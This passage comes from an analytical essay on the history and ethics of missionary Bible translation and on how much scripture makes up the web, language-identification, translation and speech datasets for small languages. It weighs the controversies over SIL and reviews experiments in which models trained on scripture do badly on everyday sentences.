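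Patience Epps and Herb Ladley went further than Handman. In a passage Jensen quotes, they argued that SIL's development work "conceals an incompatibility with the principle of self-determination", the right of communities to choose their own future. They said that besides worship, conversion changes attitudes to work, alcohol, modesty, trade and relations between men and women, and that converts often reject their parents' beliefs outright. In their view, missions therefore push small societies in the same direction as the dominant society around them does. They wanted academic linguists to set up their own institutions for community work.

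Olson replied for SIL that people take part in its work voluntarily, and that changing a culture is not the same as destroying it. He thought that calling the change that comes with contact "ethnocide" was a mistake that leads only to pessimism. This argument is stronger than it may look, because self-determination surely includes the right to adopt a new religion, and an anthropologist who would keep missionaries out is also making a decision for other people. Loggers, traders and state schools will reach most of these communities anyway, and few of them will learn the language. Jensen adds that translators today mostly work for existing churches, at the request of their members.

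But how voluntary a choice is depends on the alternatives. The Binumarien of Papua New Guinea had fallen from about 3,000 people in the early 1900s to 111 in 1959, when SIL missionaries arrived and gave them access to medical help. People in that position can hardly refuse medical help just because they dislike the missionaries' preaching.

The two sides can also agree on what happened among the Binumarien and still disagree about whether it was good. Michael Cahill, an SIL linguist whose account Jensen retells, says that Binumarien men routinely beat women, and that traditionally the first woman was believed to be a man under a curse. He says women's standing gradually rose after the villagers heard the translated story of Genesis, in which God creates both Adam and Eve good. Epps and Ladley count altered relations between men and women among the harms of conversion, while Cahill considers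 them a benefit. Cahill is not a neutral witness, but if his account is even roughly right, Binumarien men and women had different interests, and it isn't clear whose choice an outsider should have respected.

Some of SIL's own members have had doubts. Writing in *The Messenger*, one recalled a tension between the people the writer was getting to know and SIL's training and ethos. The writer welcomed SIL's recent decision to put relationships with communities ahead of language work.

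### Missions and colonial power

The anthropologist David Stoll's *Fishers of Men or Founders of Empire?* (1982), a study of SIL's politics in Latin America, describes how the same missionaries presented themselves to governments as SIL, a scientific institute, and to American churchgoers as Wycliffe Bible Translators. The governments had their own reasons to cooperate. Mexico's government supported Townsend in the 1930s because it wanted Indigenous people to learn to read, speak Spanish and become good citizens. In Ecuador, SIL had concentrated most of the Waorani, an Amazonian people, in one part of their territory by 1972, while oil companies were exploring the region.

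Mexico ended its agreement with SIL in 1979, after anthropologists objected to SIL mixing education with missionary work, but SIL stayed active there. SIL has denied the further accusation that it was a cover for the CIA. Guerrillas in Colombia who believed the accusation kidnapped and murdered an SIL worker, Chester Bitterman, in 1981.

SIL's defenders describe its motives differently. According to Christianity Today (2018), Townsend saw in Guatemala how illiteracy kept Indigenous people poor and powerless, and concluded that saving souls was not enough. SIL's Dave Pearson told critics in 2008 that nobody could do anything about the SIL of forty or fifty years ago, and took their reliance on old cases as evidence in the present organisation's favour. This is a fair defence of the current staff but a weaker one of the translations, because a New Testament from 1970 has the same wording today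 and may still be the only one in its language.

Joseph Errington's *Linguistics in a Colonial World* (2008) examines how colonial linguists, many of them missionaries, described languages and whose interests their descriptions served. Dobrin, drawing on Errington's earlier work, describes how colonists and missionaries in multilingual areas promoted one language, wrote it in the Roman alphabet and taught it in mission schools. Pupils who mastered it joined an educated class with good reasons to support the colonial order, while other ways of speaking lost prestige. In the Belgian Congo, the colonists did this with a form of Swahili from Katanga.

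Other institutions also choose standards, as a health ministry does when it settles on a spelling for its leaflets, but missions often chose first. Europeans also expected each ethnic group to have one language with clear borders, and Dobrin describes how some groups came into being after colonists had put "their" language on the map. *Ethnologue* has inherited part of this way of dividing up speech, and so has any dataset that uses its codes, because the developer has to assign every sentence to one language or another even where speakers make no such distinction.

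Webb Keane's *Christian Moderns* (2007) studies the Indonesian island of Sumba, where Dutch Calvinists had run missions. Keane found that Protestants expected words to express what the speaker sincerely believes, an idea that missionaries carried with them. By that standard, a prayer works only if the speaker means it. A ritual specialist who recites a formula need not feel anything, because the words themselves are supposed to act on the world. Dobrin explains that people who adopt the Protestant idea may come to value such speech less.

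Protestant life involves more than sincerity. Handman (2011), in *Israelite Genealogies and Christian Commitment*, objected that research of this kind had concentrated on the individual's direct relationship with God and neglected other Christian social groups. Missionaries also do not always suppress older forms. Jensen reports that Brenda Boerger's translation team in the Solomon Islands introduced traditional verse and dance into Natqgu hymn singing. These forms had begun to disappear before the team arrived, but young people were singing new songs in them by the time Boerger left. Still, missionaries who thought a spell was worthless or dangerous had little reason to write it down. If Keane is right, ritual speech is probably scarcer in mission archives than it was in village life.

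### Sanneh's defence of translation

Lamin Sanneh, a Gambian-born historian of religion, argued in *Translating the Message* (1989) that translation worked against the missionaries' own cultural ambitions. His argument starts from a theological contrast with Islam. Muslims hold that the Quran is the word of God in Arabic, and treat a translation as an aid to understanding it. Christians mostly read their scriptures in translation, and give no language the standing that Arabic has in Islam. A missionary who translates the Bible into Yoruba therefore concedes that Yoruba is fit to carry God's word, and usually has to adopt a local name for God as well.

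The practical consequences mattered just as much to Sanneh. Missionaries had to learn from native speakers, and the alphabets, grammars and dictionaries they produced had many uses outside religion. Africans who could read the Bible in their own language could also use it to argue with the missionaries. Sanneh thought this helped produce independent African churches and nationalist movements.

The letters that Batswana wrote to a mission newspaper in defence of bridewealth fit Sanneh's argument well. So does the new Lakota Bible, whose translators in South Dakota are all Lakota and use their own name for God, *Wakaŋtaŋka*. The Setswana translation that turned ancestors into demons fits it badly, at least before Batswana helped revise it. Dobrin notes that missions used European languages in some places, including the French colonies of Africa, and elsewhere favoured one local language over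 its neighbours. At most, then, Sanneh's argument shows that translation strengthened the languages missionaries picked.

Errington's and Sanneh's accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the same mission school could train both a clerk who served the colonial government and a journalist who attacked it. The two scholars disagree mainly about which result was more typical, and examples from a few languages can't settle that.

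### Whether translation keeps languages alive

*Language Vitality through Bible Translation* (2015), the collection Jensen reviewed, contains fourteen papers on this question. In one, Pamela Jean Owens, a member of the Cherokee tribe, suggests that Bible translation helped the Cherokee language survive. Hutchinson quotes the linguist K. David Harrison on the "impending loss of so many religions and worldviews". According to Christianity Today, Harrison has also called Bible translation an example of "best practice in ensuring language survival".

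The cases are less conclusive than this praise suggests. The Binumarien and their language survived, but Jensen gives most of the credit to medicine. Dobrin and Good likewise attribute SIL's successes in reviving languages to its medical and moral interventions. This is good evidence that resident missionaries can save a language, but much weaker evidence that translating a book can.

SIL reformed the spelling of Agutaynen, a language of the Philippines, taught literacy and supported local arts. The language moved from "Vigorous" to "Written" on EGIDS, a standard scale of language vitality. But that change mainly means that people now write the language, which a literacy programme can achieve without changing how many parents speak it to their children.

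The choice of languages also biases the comparison. Since SIL prefers languages that seem likely to last, those with a Bible would probably be healthier than those without one even if translation had no effect. SIL's judgement can also be wrong. One commenter at Languagehat was working on a language that missionaries had abandoned as doomed about thirty years earlier, and it still had speakers. A fair test would compare languages of similar size and health, some with translation projects and some without, and follow them for a generation. The papers Jensen describes are case studies, several of them by people who worked on the projects. Many describe the outcome as still unknown, and one reports no visible success so far.

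Literacy can't remove the economic pressure on a small language. An article from Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, describes people who are loyal to their language but ashamed to speak it outside the village, because other languages lead to schooling, jobs and political office. When Papua New Guinea began teaching young children in local languages in the 1990s, SIL helped train teachers and write materials. According to another Languagehat commenter, some parents disliked these schools because the local language would not get their children jobs in the capital.

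### The quality of the grammars and texts

The scholarly record is easier to defend. SIL has published 2,500 titles on Papua New Guinea alone, according to Athabasca University's *Summer Institute of Linguistics (SIL) During the Colonial Era*. Missionaries were the first to tell European scholars about the two kinds of "we" found in languages such as Maya. More recently, mission linguists documented languages that put the object first in a sentence, an order linguists had barely known. Olson's research led to the first new symbol in the International Phonetic Alphabet for more than a decade. Kenneth Pike and Eugene Nida, two of SIL's early linguists, wrote handbooks that still influence how universities teach fieldwork.

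Several linguists commenting on the blog Languagehat thought much of the missionaries' everyday linguistic work was excellent, often better than what academics produce, but one said that SIL's data had usually needed reinterpreting. Another described a failure that matters a great deal for anyone who reuses the texts. Some languages require speakers to mark how they know something, for example whether they saw an event or only heard about it. A translator who misses this can write an account of the crucifixion in which the narrator claims to have been there. The same commenter said that missionaries had sometimes created a special religious register without realising it, then presented it as ordinary speech.

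These are blog comments, and the second gives no names or numbers. But Dobrin describes a similar process in general terms, in which features of the translated Bible may come to sound "prayerful" to speakers over time. A good grammar can therefore exist alongside a translation that is a poor sample of the language. A text file of verses lacks the notes that a grammar's author can add to warn readers that a form occurs only in church.

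### From linguists to language technology

Hutchinson sees linguists' reliance on SIL as a forerunner of language-technology researchers' reliance on Bible translations. In both cases, missionaries had already done slow, expensive work that the researchers' own professions did not reward, and the researchers tended to say little about its purpose. Hutchinson searched the main archive of language-technology papers for the phrase "the Bible is" and found that the papers using it mostly stressed the Bible's availability, convenience, size and number of languages, and seldom mentioned that it is a religious book. Of 88 papers Hutchinson examined more closely, 48% dealt with at least one Indigenous language.

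In one respect, language models depend on missionary translation more deeply than linguists depend on SIL's tools, because the models are trained on the translators' sentences, which developers often can't read. A linguist can write anything in an SIL font and can ask a speaker about a doubtful entry in an SIL word list. Many multilingual datasets and translation models, including Meta's NLLB, also label their languages with the codes SIL maintains.

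Translators' choice of languages affects language models, because a language they passed over as too close to extinction may have no digital text at all. Their choice of dialect, the genres that nobody wrote down, and the habits of speech used only in church also matter. Much of the older dispute has little bearing on a model trained on these translations. Whether missionaries saved the Binumarien and what motivated Townsend make no difference to what a model learns from a Binumarien Gospel.

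The question of whether language documentation may serve conversion changes when someone reuses the text. A developer who trains a model on a New Testament isn't trying to convert anyone, but Hutchinson asks what follows if the developer buys the translation from a missionary organisation that spends the money on more evangelism. Someone who judges actions by their results would have to weigh that evangelism against the benefits of a working translation system. Someone who cares more about how the developer got the text would ask whether the translators were fairly paid and whether the community consented. Olson's point about voluntary participation doesn't settle this, because people who agreed to a translation for church did not necessarily agree to its use in a chatbot. The Krung Christians may have wanted a Bible to read at funerals, but a model trained on it would also reproduce the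 language of their non-Christian relatives, who never asked for the translation.

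## How much of the training and test data is scripture

Few papers that use Bible translations are about translating the Bible. Hutchinson sampled 88 papers from the top 100 results of a search for "bible", and only three were about Bible translation. About 23% were about machine translation in general, and 18% introduced a new corpus or lexical resource. A similar search for "koran" gave 64 relevant papers. Nearly three-quarters of these were about machine translation, usually with verses as test sentences.

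These numbers show only that the practice is common. Hutchinson ran the "bible" search ten times on one day in August 2023 and got between 1,920 and 3,890 papers. A paper can also mention the Bible even if no model was trained on it. More than 60% of the sampled papers dated from 2019 or later, but the whole field grew so much that scripture's share of research may not have risen. Measuring how much of a model's text is scripture requires examining the datasets.

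### Web text

The broadest audit is in *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset of 5 billion non-English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The dataset covers 1,868 language-script pairs, so a language written in two scripts counts twice. In 1,320 of these pairs (71%), more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Bible sites supply most of these documents, and Wikipedia is a large source for only a few small languages.

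For each small language, the team used web addresses to list the sites its documents came from. They averaged each site's share across languages to find the most common ones, then labelled the top sites by hand. Their list has 39 Bible sites and four from the Wikipedia family.

This method counts some non-biblical text as biblical. Its list of Bible sites includes jw.org, where the Jehovah's Witnesses publish their magazines, and the website of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The method also misses some religious text, since a parish blog that isn't on the list counts as ordinary web text. The result therefore measures religious publishing by large organisations, and only roughly measures scripture data.

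Many of these collections are also tiny. Of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs, 642 have 100 documents or fewer, and often fewer than 20, so a few Bible chapters can make up the majority. By contrast, Russian alone takes up 5.8 of the dataset's 20 terabytes. Scripture is a very small part of FineWeb2 as a whole, but it makes up nearly all of the text in hundreds of languages.

An earlier audit gave a much lower figure. MADLAD-400, a dataset released in 2023, also came from Common Crawl, and its makers audited a preliminary version in 498 languages. According to Hutchinson, they found "significant amounts" of Bible text in 141 languages (28%), of Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37, and of Latter-day Saints text in two. They reported none from the Quran. The 28% and 71% figures don't show how the web changed between the two datasets, because the teams used different criteria and FineWeb2 covers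 nearly four times as many languages. Most of the additional languages probably have little online except scripture.

### Language identification

Before anyone can build a dataset for a small language, software has to find the pages written in it. FineWeb2 used GlotLID, a language identification program that recognises about 1,900 languages. *ConLID* (Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2025) breaks down GlotLID's training data by source. The data has 2,099 labels, including 161 catch-all labels for undetermined text. Among the other 1,938 labels, 1,254 have only Bible text and 1,766 have at least some. This count is more reliable than the one for web pages because the source of each text is known.

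The Bible-only languages average 22,874 sentences each. Foroutan and colleagues call a language high-resource if it has at least 10,000, so a language with a complete Bible and no other text qualifies, though it would be low-resource by almost any other standard.

Programs like GlotLID identify a language mostly by its spelling. They break each word into short runs of characters, turn each run into a list of numbers, average the lists over the sentence and pick the language that best fits the average. If the training text is all scripture, the program learns the character runs of "shepherd" and "Pharisee" along with those of the language's common words and endings. A text message full of abbreviations and English loanwords contains many runs that are missing from that training text.

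Foroutan and colleagues trained a language identification program on Bible text alone and tested it on several kinds of text. The F1 scores below combine precision (how often the program's labels are right) with recall (how much of a language's text the program finds). A perfect score is 1.

| Test text | Languages with 10,000 or more training sentences | Languages with fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 0.996 | 0.988 |
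| Translated Wikimedia articles (FLORES-200) | 0.894 | 0.837 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 0.885 | 0.796 |
| Stories and books | 0.852 | 0.764 |
| News and Wikipedia | 0.800 | 0.751 |
| Chat logs, scraped web text and translation datasets | 0.593 | 0.643 |

The identifier is almost perfect on scripture and poor on chat and web text. Chat messages are short and messy, and each row covers a different set of languages, so not all of this drop is due to training on scripture. Training a second identifier on the same number of sentences from news or conversation would show how much of the drop is due to scripture.

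On the human rights declaration, the identifier trained only on Bible text scored just below the one trained on all of the GlotLID sources, which reached 0.893. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that having only Bible text doesn't by itself explain poor results. But the declaration is formal, carefully edited prose, so it is a much easier test for a Bible-trained identifier than a web forum would be.

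They also tried to make identifiers depend less on subject matter. Their training method pulls together sentences in the same language and pushes apart sentences in different languages. One version contrasts sentences from the same domain where possible, such as a Bible verse in one language with a Bible verse in another, so the program can't rely on biblical content to tell them apart. With varied training data, the general method raised scores on the declaration by 3.2 percentage points for the languages with the least data. With the Bible alone, the gains were mostly about one point or less, which suggests that a better method can't do much without other text.

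Language identification errors also affect the audits. Foroutan and colleagues compared their identifier's labels with GlotLID's on a sample of FineWeb2. The two agreed on about 91% of documents in the larger languages, but on only 59% in the smallest. Nobody knows the correct language for most of the disputed documents. A language's "non-biblical" documents may therefore be in another language, often a closely related one.

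### Translation and speech data

Translation models depend on scripture even more directly, because the Bible is often the only text that exists in both languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system from Meta for about 1,600 languages. The paper lists about 600 million Bible sentences in roughly 1,600 languages among the system's training data. The other large sources of translated text are a collection of dictionaries with 2 billion entries in about 1,000 languages, and 500 million sentences in the 200 languages that Meta's earlier NLLB model covered. The Bible makes up about half of the translated sentences on the list, not counting the dictionaries or text that Meta generated by machine.

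The 600 million is the number of training examples Meta could make from scripture, which is much larger than the number of different sentences it had. A Bible has about 31,000 verses, so one Bible in each of 1,600 languages would come to only about 50 million verses. The total probably includes several translations into some languages, and the same verse paired with more than one other language.

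Alastruey and colleagues write that the Bible covers few subjects and that its language is often old and formal. They say that learning to understand such language might be fine, but that a model that generates it would have a "very unnatural style" and make various translation errors. They accept this risk because no other source covers as many languages, and they try to reduce it by adding other sources. For example, they commissioned translations of about 2,200 new sentences, including dialogue and casual writing, into 109 languages, though most of the 1,600 languages still have no such translations.

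Speech models also depend on scripture. Scripture and other religious recordings are among the only speech data available for many small languages, according to *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026). These recordings make up a substantial part of the training data for the largest multilingual speech models, covering about 1,300 languages in one model and more than 4,000 in another.

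### Two possible feedback loops

A dataset full of scripture could make later datasets even more biblical. For example, a language identification program trained on the Bible might keep pages that resemble it and reject others.

FineWeb2's language filter can raise the share of scripture by removing other pages. GlotLID gives each page's language label a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the pipeline drops pages that score below the language's median minus one standard deviation, with the cut-off kept between 0.3 and 0.9. Suppose that most of the pages in some language are Bible chapters, which GlotLID identifies easily, so the median is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The cut-off is then 0.88, and the pipeline would drop a page of football results that scored 0.8.

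Later quality filtering could add to the effect. The pipeline filters pages by features such as word length and the share of lines that end in punctuation, usually using Wikipedia as the standard for what is normal in a language. If a language has no Wikipedia, the pipeline uses GlotLID's training corpus, which for most such languages is likely to be the Bible. For Omnilingual MT, Meta's team similarly set its cut-offs for web text based on GlotLID's confidence scores for Bible verses.

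Penedo and colleagues attribute the biblical character of their small-language data to two causes: the shortage of other text online and the narrow range of sources used to train the language identifier. The Bible-only experiment supports the second explanation, but there is no estimate of how much each contributes. A direct test would be to collect everyday pages by hand in a few dozen of these languages, run them through the pipeline and count how many it keeps. The bias in identification is well supported, but the feedback loop is a conjecture, because it also requires developers to train new identifiers on the pages that the old ones selected.

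Bible translation could create the other loop. Translators increasingly use AI to produce first drafts, and the eBible benchmark described earlier is meant to improve these drafts. Evangelicals Now's *Translating the Bible with AI* (2026) cites the linguist Randall Tan, who says that organisations such as Wycliffe and SIL want 95% of people to have a full Bible in their language by 2033. The article argues that meeting this goal means taking AI's role seriously. Translations published online can end up in the next web dataset. A model trained on that dataset would then learn the language partly from the output of an earlier model that had itself learned from scripture.

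This loop is also a conjecture, and a weaker one, because human translators revise the drafts and it isn't clear how much of the machine's wording survives. To show that the loop exists, researchers would need to identify published translations that began as AI drafts, find them in a training dataset and check whether models had picked up their errors. FineWeb2 can't contain many such translations, because its most recent pages date from April 2024.

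Something similar has already happened inside Meta, where machine translations were used for training without being published first. For many of the languages in Omnilingual MT, the Bible was the only translated text, so the team used machine translation to make more. They had models translate web text and trained the next model on the resulting pairs. One of the translating models had been trained on Bible translations in more than 1,700 languages. The process is fairly safe when the original web text is in the small language, because only the English side is artificial. But the team also had models translate educational web pages out of English, which makes the small-language side artificial.

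Meta trained a model on the output of a Bible-trained one, and the results suggest that this improved its translation of ordinary text. In a trial with a smaller model, adding this machine-made text raised the score for translating from English into the least-resourced languages from 20.0 to 24.3 on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. The test sentences came from Wikipedia, news and travel guides. In a separate trial, the least-resourced languages did best when machine-made text was about 10 to 20% of the training mix. These scores can't show whether the new model also picked up a scriptural style.

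### Testing on scripture

Scripture is also the main test material for many languages, which makes it hard to tell how well models handle anything else. For its widest test, Meta's team set aside the Gospel of John. They chose a Gospel because the Gospels are the most widely translated books of the Bible, and John because it differs most from the other three. Even so, about 30% of its verses are close in meaning to verses elsewhere in the Bible. For example, Jesus promises in John to do anything his followers ask in his name, and Matthew has a very similar promise about prayer, so a model trained on Matthew has already been trained on something close to a test verse.

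Alastruey and colleagues also warn of contamination in the usual sense, where a model has trained on the test itself. Meta kept John out of its own translation data, but the general-purpose models that the team built on or compared with have probably trained on the whole Bible.

Most of the languages have no test except the Gospel of John. The Gospel test covers 1,561 language varieties, while the other two tests, which use material such as news, travel guides and conversation, cover 213 and 275. Together the three tests cover 1,714 varieties, so at least 1,226 have only the Gospel test. Tests on other material are scarcest for languages with little training data, where they would be most useful. Of the 1,561 varieties in the Gospel test, 1,289 have between 1,000 and 40,000 translated sentences to train on, roughly a Bible's worth or less.

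A low score on John is still informative, because a model that has trained on the rest of the New Testament and can't translate a Gospel is unlikely to manage everyday messages. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model can translate such messages, so Meta's claim to offer useful translation from 1,600 languages is less well supported for the languages with only this test than for the few hundred with others.

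The problem is older than Omnilingual MT. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025), a paper on translation for Guinea-Bissau Creole, cites a 2020 study in which researchers trained translation models on Bibles in more than 1,000 languages and tested them on other Bible verses. It also describes a 2021 study of Basque and Navajo, in which researchers added dictionary data to Bible data and found no improvement. But they tested on the Bible, where words for modern things rarely appear, so the test couldn't have detected even a large improvement on newspaper articles.

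Krahn and Fosler-Lussier trained a simple mapping from a speech model's internal representation of a recording to the representation of its English translation, then measured how often it picked out the right sentence from the whole test set. XEUS, the model that covers more than 4,000 languages, got 60% right on New Testament recordings but only 33% on sentences from Wikipedia. Training on religious recordings may not explain this gap, because a model trained only on English speech also did better on the Bible recordings, averaging 48% against 13% for languages other than English on the Wikipedia ones.

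They attribute the advantage on scripture to each Bible recording having a single narrator. The mapping can rely on features of one voice and one recording set-up, whereas the Wikipedia sentences come from many speakers, with different ones in training and testing. The two tests also cover mostly different languages. Some of the advantage therefore comes from how Bibles are recorded rather than from their content.

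In *OpenBibleTTS*, Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-speech systems on Bible recordings in 37 languages. Native speakers of ten of these languages then rated the systems' readings of Bible verses, Wikipedia sentences and conversational sentences. EveryVoice, the best of the Bible-trained systems, got its highest ratings on scripture and did worse on both other kinds of text. Ratings for Gemini, a commercial Google system with no special training on these recordings, fell less on average.

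The pattern reversed in Hausa, Yoruba, Shona and Oromo, the four languages with the fewest resources, where EveryVoice handled unfamiliar text better than any other system, including Gemini. The result is tentative because each language had only three raters and 20 sentences of each kind, but it suggests that a system trained on scripture can be the best one available for everyday use, even if it reads scripture better than other text.

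### Share of the data and influence on the model

An audit measures what is in a dataset, which can differ from what a model is trained on because developers often repeat some documents during training and use others once. Penedo and colleagues, for instance, recommend repeating certain documents up to ten times, depending on how many copies of them the web contained. Audits of open datasets also don't cover the best-known chatbots, whose makers don't publish comparable breakdowns of their training data.

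Even an exact figure for scripture's share of the training data in a language would not measure its influence, because models also draw on related languages. Alastruey and colleagues found that their model did very well in some languages with fewer than 1,000 translated sentences, far less than a New Testament. They suspect that these languages closely resemble others with more data. If scripture makes up 95% of the text in two languages but only one has a well-resourced relative, a model might still write the two very differently.

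Krahn and Fosler-Lussier's experiment offers some direct evidence of transfer between languages. They trained the mapping on every language in the Wikipedia test except one, then tested it on that one. With the largest speech model, it averaged 33% correct, compared with 30% for mappings trained on the language itself. The comparison slightly favors transfer because the shared mapping was trained on many more recordings. The speech model's original training data may also have included the omitted language. But training on other languages clearly made up for a shortage of examples.

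Transfer seems to help models understand a language more than it helps them write it. When Meta's team tested existing models on its 1,600 languages, many could interpret a small language but couldn't write anything resembling it. A model can work out a sentence's meaning from general knowledge and words it recognises from related languages, but it needs the language's own words and endings to write one, and its only source for these may be a Bible. Scripture therefore probably influences how a model writes in a small language more than how well it reads one.

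## Translation experiments: scripture-trained models on everyday sentences

A model trained on scripture can score very well on other scripture passages. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* reports a BLEU score of 39.97 on test sentences from the same mostly biblical collection as the training data. Scores are far lower when the test sentences come from dictionaries, folk tales or newspapers.

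### Training on scripture alone

Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, compared scripture with other text as training data for translating Guarani Mbya, a language with about 8,000 speakers, mostly in the south and south-east of Brazil, into English. They fine-tuned separate copies of a 2019 German-to-English translator, a small model by today's standards. They trained one copy on 6,340 New Testament verses and another on 3,155 sentences from a dictionary, a collection of short stories and some teaching texts. They trained a third on both sets at once, and a fourth on the verses first and then the other sentences.

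The team tested every copy on 300 more sentences from the dictionary and its companion texts, and on 970 verses of Matthew. They treated the 300 sentences as representative of everyday use, although the source texts include stories about giants and a village of hares.

| Training text | Everyday sentences, BLEU | Everyday sentences, chrF | Matthew, BLEU | Matthew, chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Guarani | 1 | 12 | 1 | 15 |
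| New Testament verses | 7 | 20 | 24 | 46 |
| Everyday sentences | 11 | 25 | 3 | 21 |
| Verses, then everyday sentences | 15 | 32 | 11 | 35 |
| Both at once | 15 | 32 | 28 | 50 |

A model trained on everyday sentences translated other everyday sentences better than a model trained on twice as many Bible verses. But it was nearly useless for translating the Gospel of Matthew, so neither kind of text prepared a model to translate the other.

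The gap was wider in Guinea-Bissau Creole, or Kiriol, a Portuguese-based creole that more than 90% of people in Guinea-Bissau use. In *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, researchers trained models from scratch on about 36,000 Bible verses and paragraphs from the *Watchtower* to translate Kiriol to and from English and Portuguese. They trained each model five times because the result depends partly on random starting values. The models averaged about 21 BLEU on Bible verses and 4.23 on 1,000 dictionary sentences, such as one about a grandfather's heart attack.

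Adelani, Alabi and colleagues (2022), in *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!*, measured the same drop in 16 African languages. They fine-tuned M2M-100, a translation model for 100 languages, on religious text and tested it on religious text and news. Its BLEU scores were 59% to 96% lower on news. The loss was greatest for Ghomálá', a language of Cameroon for which the team had only 8,000 verses. For translation into Zulu, it was 67% even with 667,000 religious sentences. Nigerian Pidgin had the smallest loss despite having only 23,000 sentences, probably because it is so close to English.

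The comparison can't quite show that a large enough amount of religious text solves part of the problem, because the variety of subjects may have mattered as much as the number of sentences. The largest collections came from the Jehovah's Witnesses' magazines, which also cover family life and current affairs, while several of the smallest were Bibles.

A mismatch between training and test text lowers translation quality even when neither is religious. In *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025), a model that translated Bhili, a language of western India, into Hindi scored 60.09 on chrF++ for government text like its training data but only 33.40 for school textbooks.

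### One sentence through three models

A sentence from the Guarani test set shows how the translations go wrong. In the correct English version, a giant kills "two or three peccaries", a kind of wild pig, each time he goes to the woods.

The model trained on scripture produced "but the one who comes after him will eat the bread", followed by a description of the bread coming out of his mouth. The vocabulary is unsurprising, since the New Testament often mentions bread and never mentions peccaries. The register also changed, as "the one who comes after" sounds like John the Baptist announcing Jesus. The translation model could write ordinary English before the team fine-tuned it, so learning Guarani from verses apparently changed its English too.

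The model trained on everyday sentences produced a translation in which somebody goes to the woods to kill two coatis, relatives of the raccoon, "one of whom was a shotgun". The translation omits the giant and adds a gun, but it is recognisably about hunting. The model trained on both sets translated the giant, the woods and the number correctly, but wrongly had the giant going there to "kill two or three people".

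This last translation scored highest, with a BLEU of 22 and a chrF of 48. The everyday model's version got 11 and 32, and the scripture model's got 2 and 20. The ranking is reasonable, but neither score reflects how serious a mistake is. Turning the pigs into people loses a few matching characters, about as many as a harmless synonym would.

Adelani and colleagues give milder examples from models trained on religious text. In the translation of a Luganda sentence about the world's first full novel, the novel became a "scroll", which roughly kept the meaning but changed the register. In a Bambara sentence translated into French, a political transition that rests on three pillars became a "power of the middle" that rests on three grasshoppers. Models also trained on news produced "book" and "pillars".

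All of these models wrote English or French. A model that has to write the low-resource language has usually seen much less text in the language it must produce. Marashian, Rice and colleagues (2024), in *From Priest to Doctor*, simulated this situation with five European languages that were missing from the pretraining of their base model, mBART. They trained it with Bible verses as its only translated text and had it translate from English into each language. It averaged about 1 BLEU on government and medical sentences. One medical sentence was an instruction to use an eye ointment after any other eye medicine. The Maltese output, translated back into English with Google Translate, was about another woman and ended "she should be punished in the end".

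### What a few hundred everyday sentences add

The Kiriol researchers next mixed dictionary sentences that weren't in the test into the religious text. Adding 300 sentences raised the average score by 4 points, to 8.2, and adding 600 raised it to 9.7. Repeating the same 600 five times in the training data brought it to 10.9, a gain of 6.7 points over religious text alone, but repeating them ten times gave a slightly lower score. The best mixture, which also contained a word list and some articles about the Jehovah's Witnesses' use of donations, averaged 11.9.

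The six hundred sentences had a remarkable effect on the score given that they made up less than 2% of the training text. A list of almost 2,000 individual words added only a little more than half a point. The models seem to have benefited more from examples of how ordinary short sentences are put together than from extra vocabulary.

A native speaker rated 25 translations in each direction from the models trained on religious text alone, and 25 from the models trained with 600 extra sentences. The average ratings for accuracy and fluency were almost the same, despite the higher BLEU scores. The researchers suspect that both sets of translations were too poor for the difference to show. This is plausible, because a rise in BLEU from 4 to 10 may only mean that a bad translation contains a few more of the right words.

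To test the effect of quantity, Domingues and colleagues trained their Guarani model on 500, 1,000 and 1,500 everyday sentences and got BLEU scores of 6, 7 and 8, compared with 11 for the full set. By BLEU, 1,000 everyday sentences did as well as 6,340 verses, and by chrF about 1,500 did, so one everyday sentence did as much as roughly four to six verses in this test.

The newest experiment of this kind concerns Limbum, a language of Cameroon. Ntohsi, Tuyishimire and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Initialization for Unseen Low-resource Languages in Multilingual NMT*, fine-tuned Meta's NLLB on 5,904 New Testament verses and 1,166 dictionary entries. The model scored 25.48 on chrF++ for other dictionary entries. Without the dictionary in the training data, that score fell to 15.30, while the score on New Testament verses hardly changed. Pretraining mattered even more than the dictionary,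 since a model trained from scratch on the same verses and entries scored only 6.36 on the dictionary test.

These results probably overstate what a small dataset can do, because in all three languages the extra training sentences came from the same dictionary or story collection as the test sentences. Dictionary examples tend to be short and simple, and one author often writes them all. A model can score higher by learning that style without getting better at translating text messages.

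Adelani and colleagues provide better evidence that training on one kind of text can improve translation of other kinds. They fine-tuned M2M-100 on a few thousand news sentences and measured the results in spBLEU, which is based on matching word pieces instead of whole words. The model's score for translating Wikipedia text into Igbo rose from 2.8 to 19.9, and its score on religious text in Igbo rose from 1.0 to 10.3. The news covered politics, sport, culture, technology and religion, so it may simply have been a broader sample of the language than scripture is.

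They also found, for three language pairs, that fine-tuning a model on 2,500 news sentences was enough to beat one trained from scratch on news plus a larger body of religious text. Only the fine-tuned model was pretrained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of news versus scripture. But the result is still important for a small team deciding how to spend its money, since professional translators can manage 2,500 sentences. Adelani (2022), in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, extended the news collection to 21 languages and again concluded that fine-tuning a large model on a small set of good translations works best.

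A model can translate general text better than the Bible if its training data includes enough professional translation. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) describes a system trained on both professional translations and Bible text for Kokborok, a language of north-east India. When translating into English, the system scored 38.56 BLEU on general sentences and 28.03 on Bible verses.

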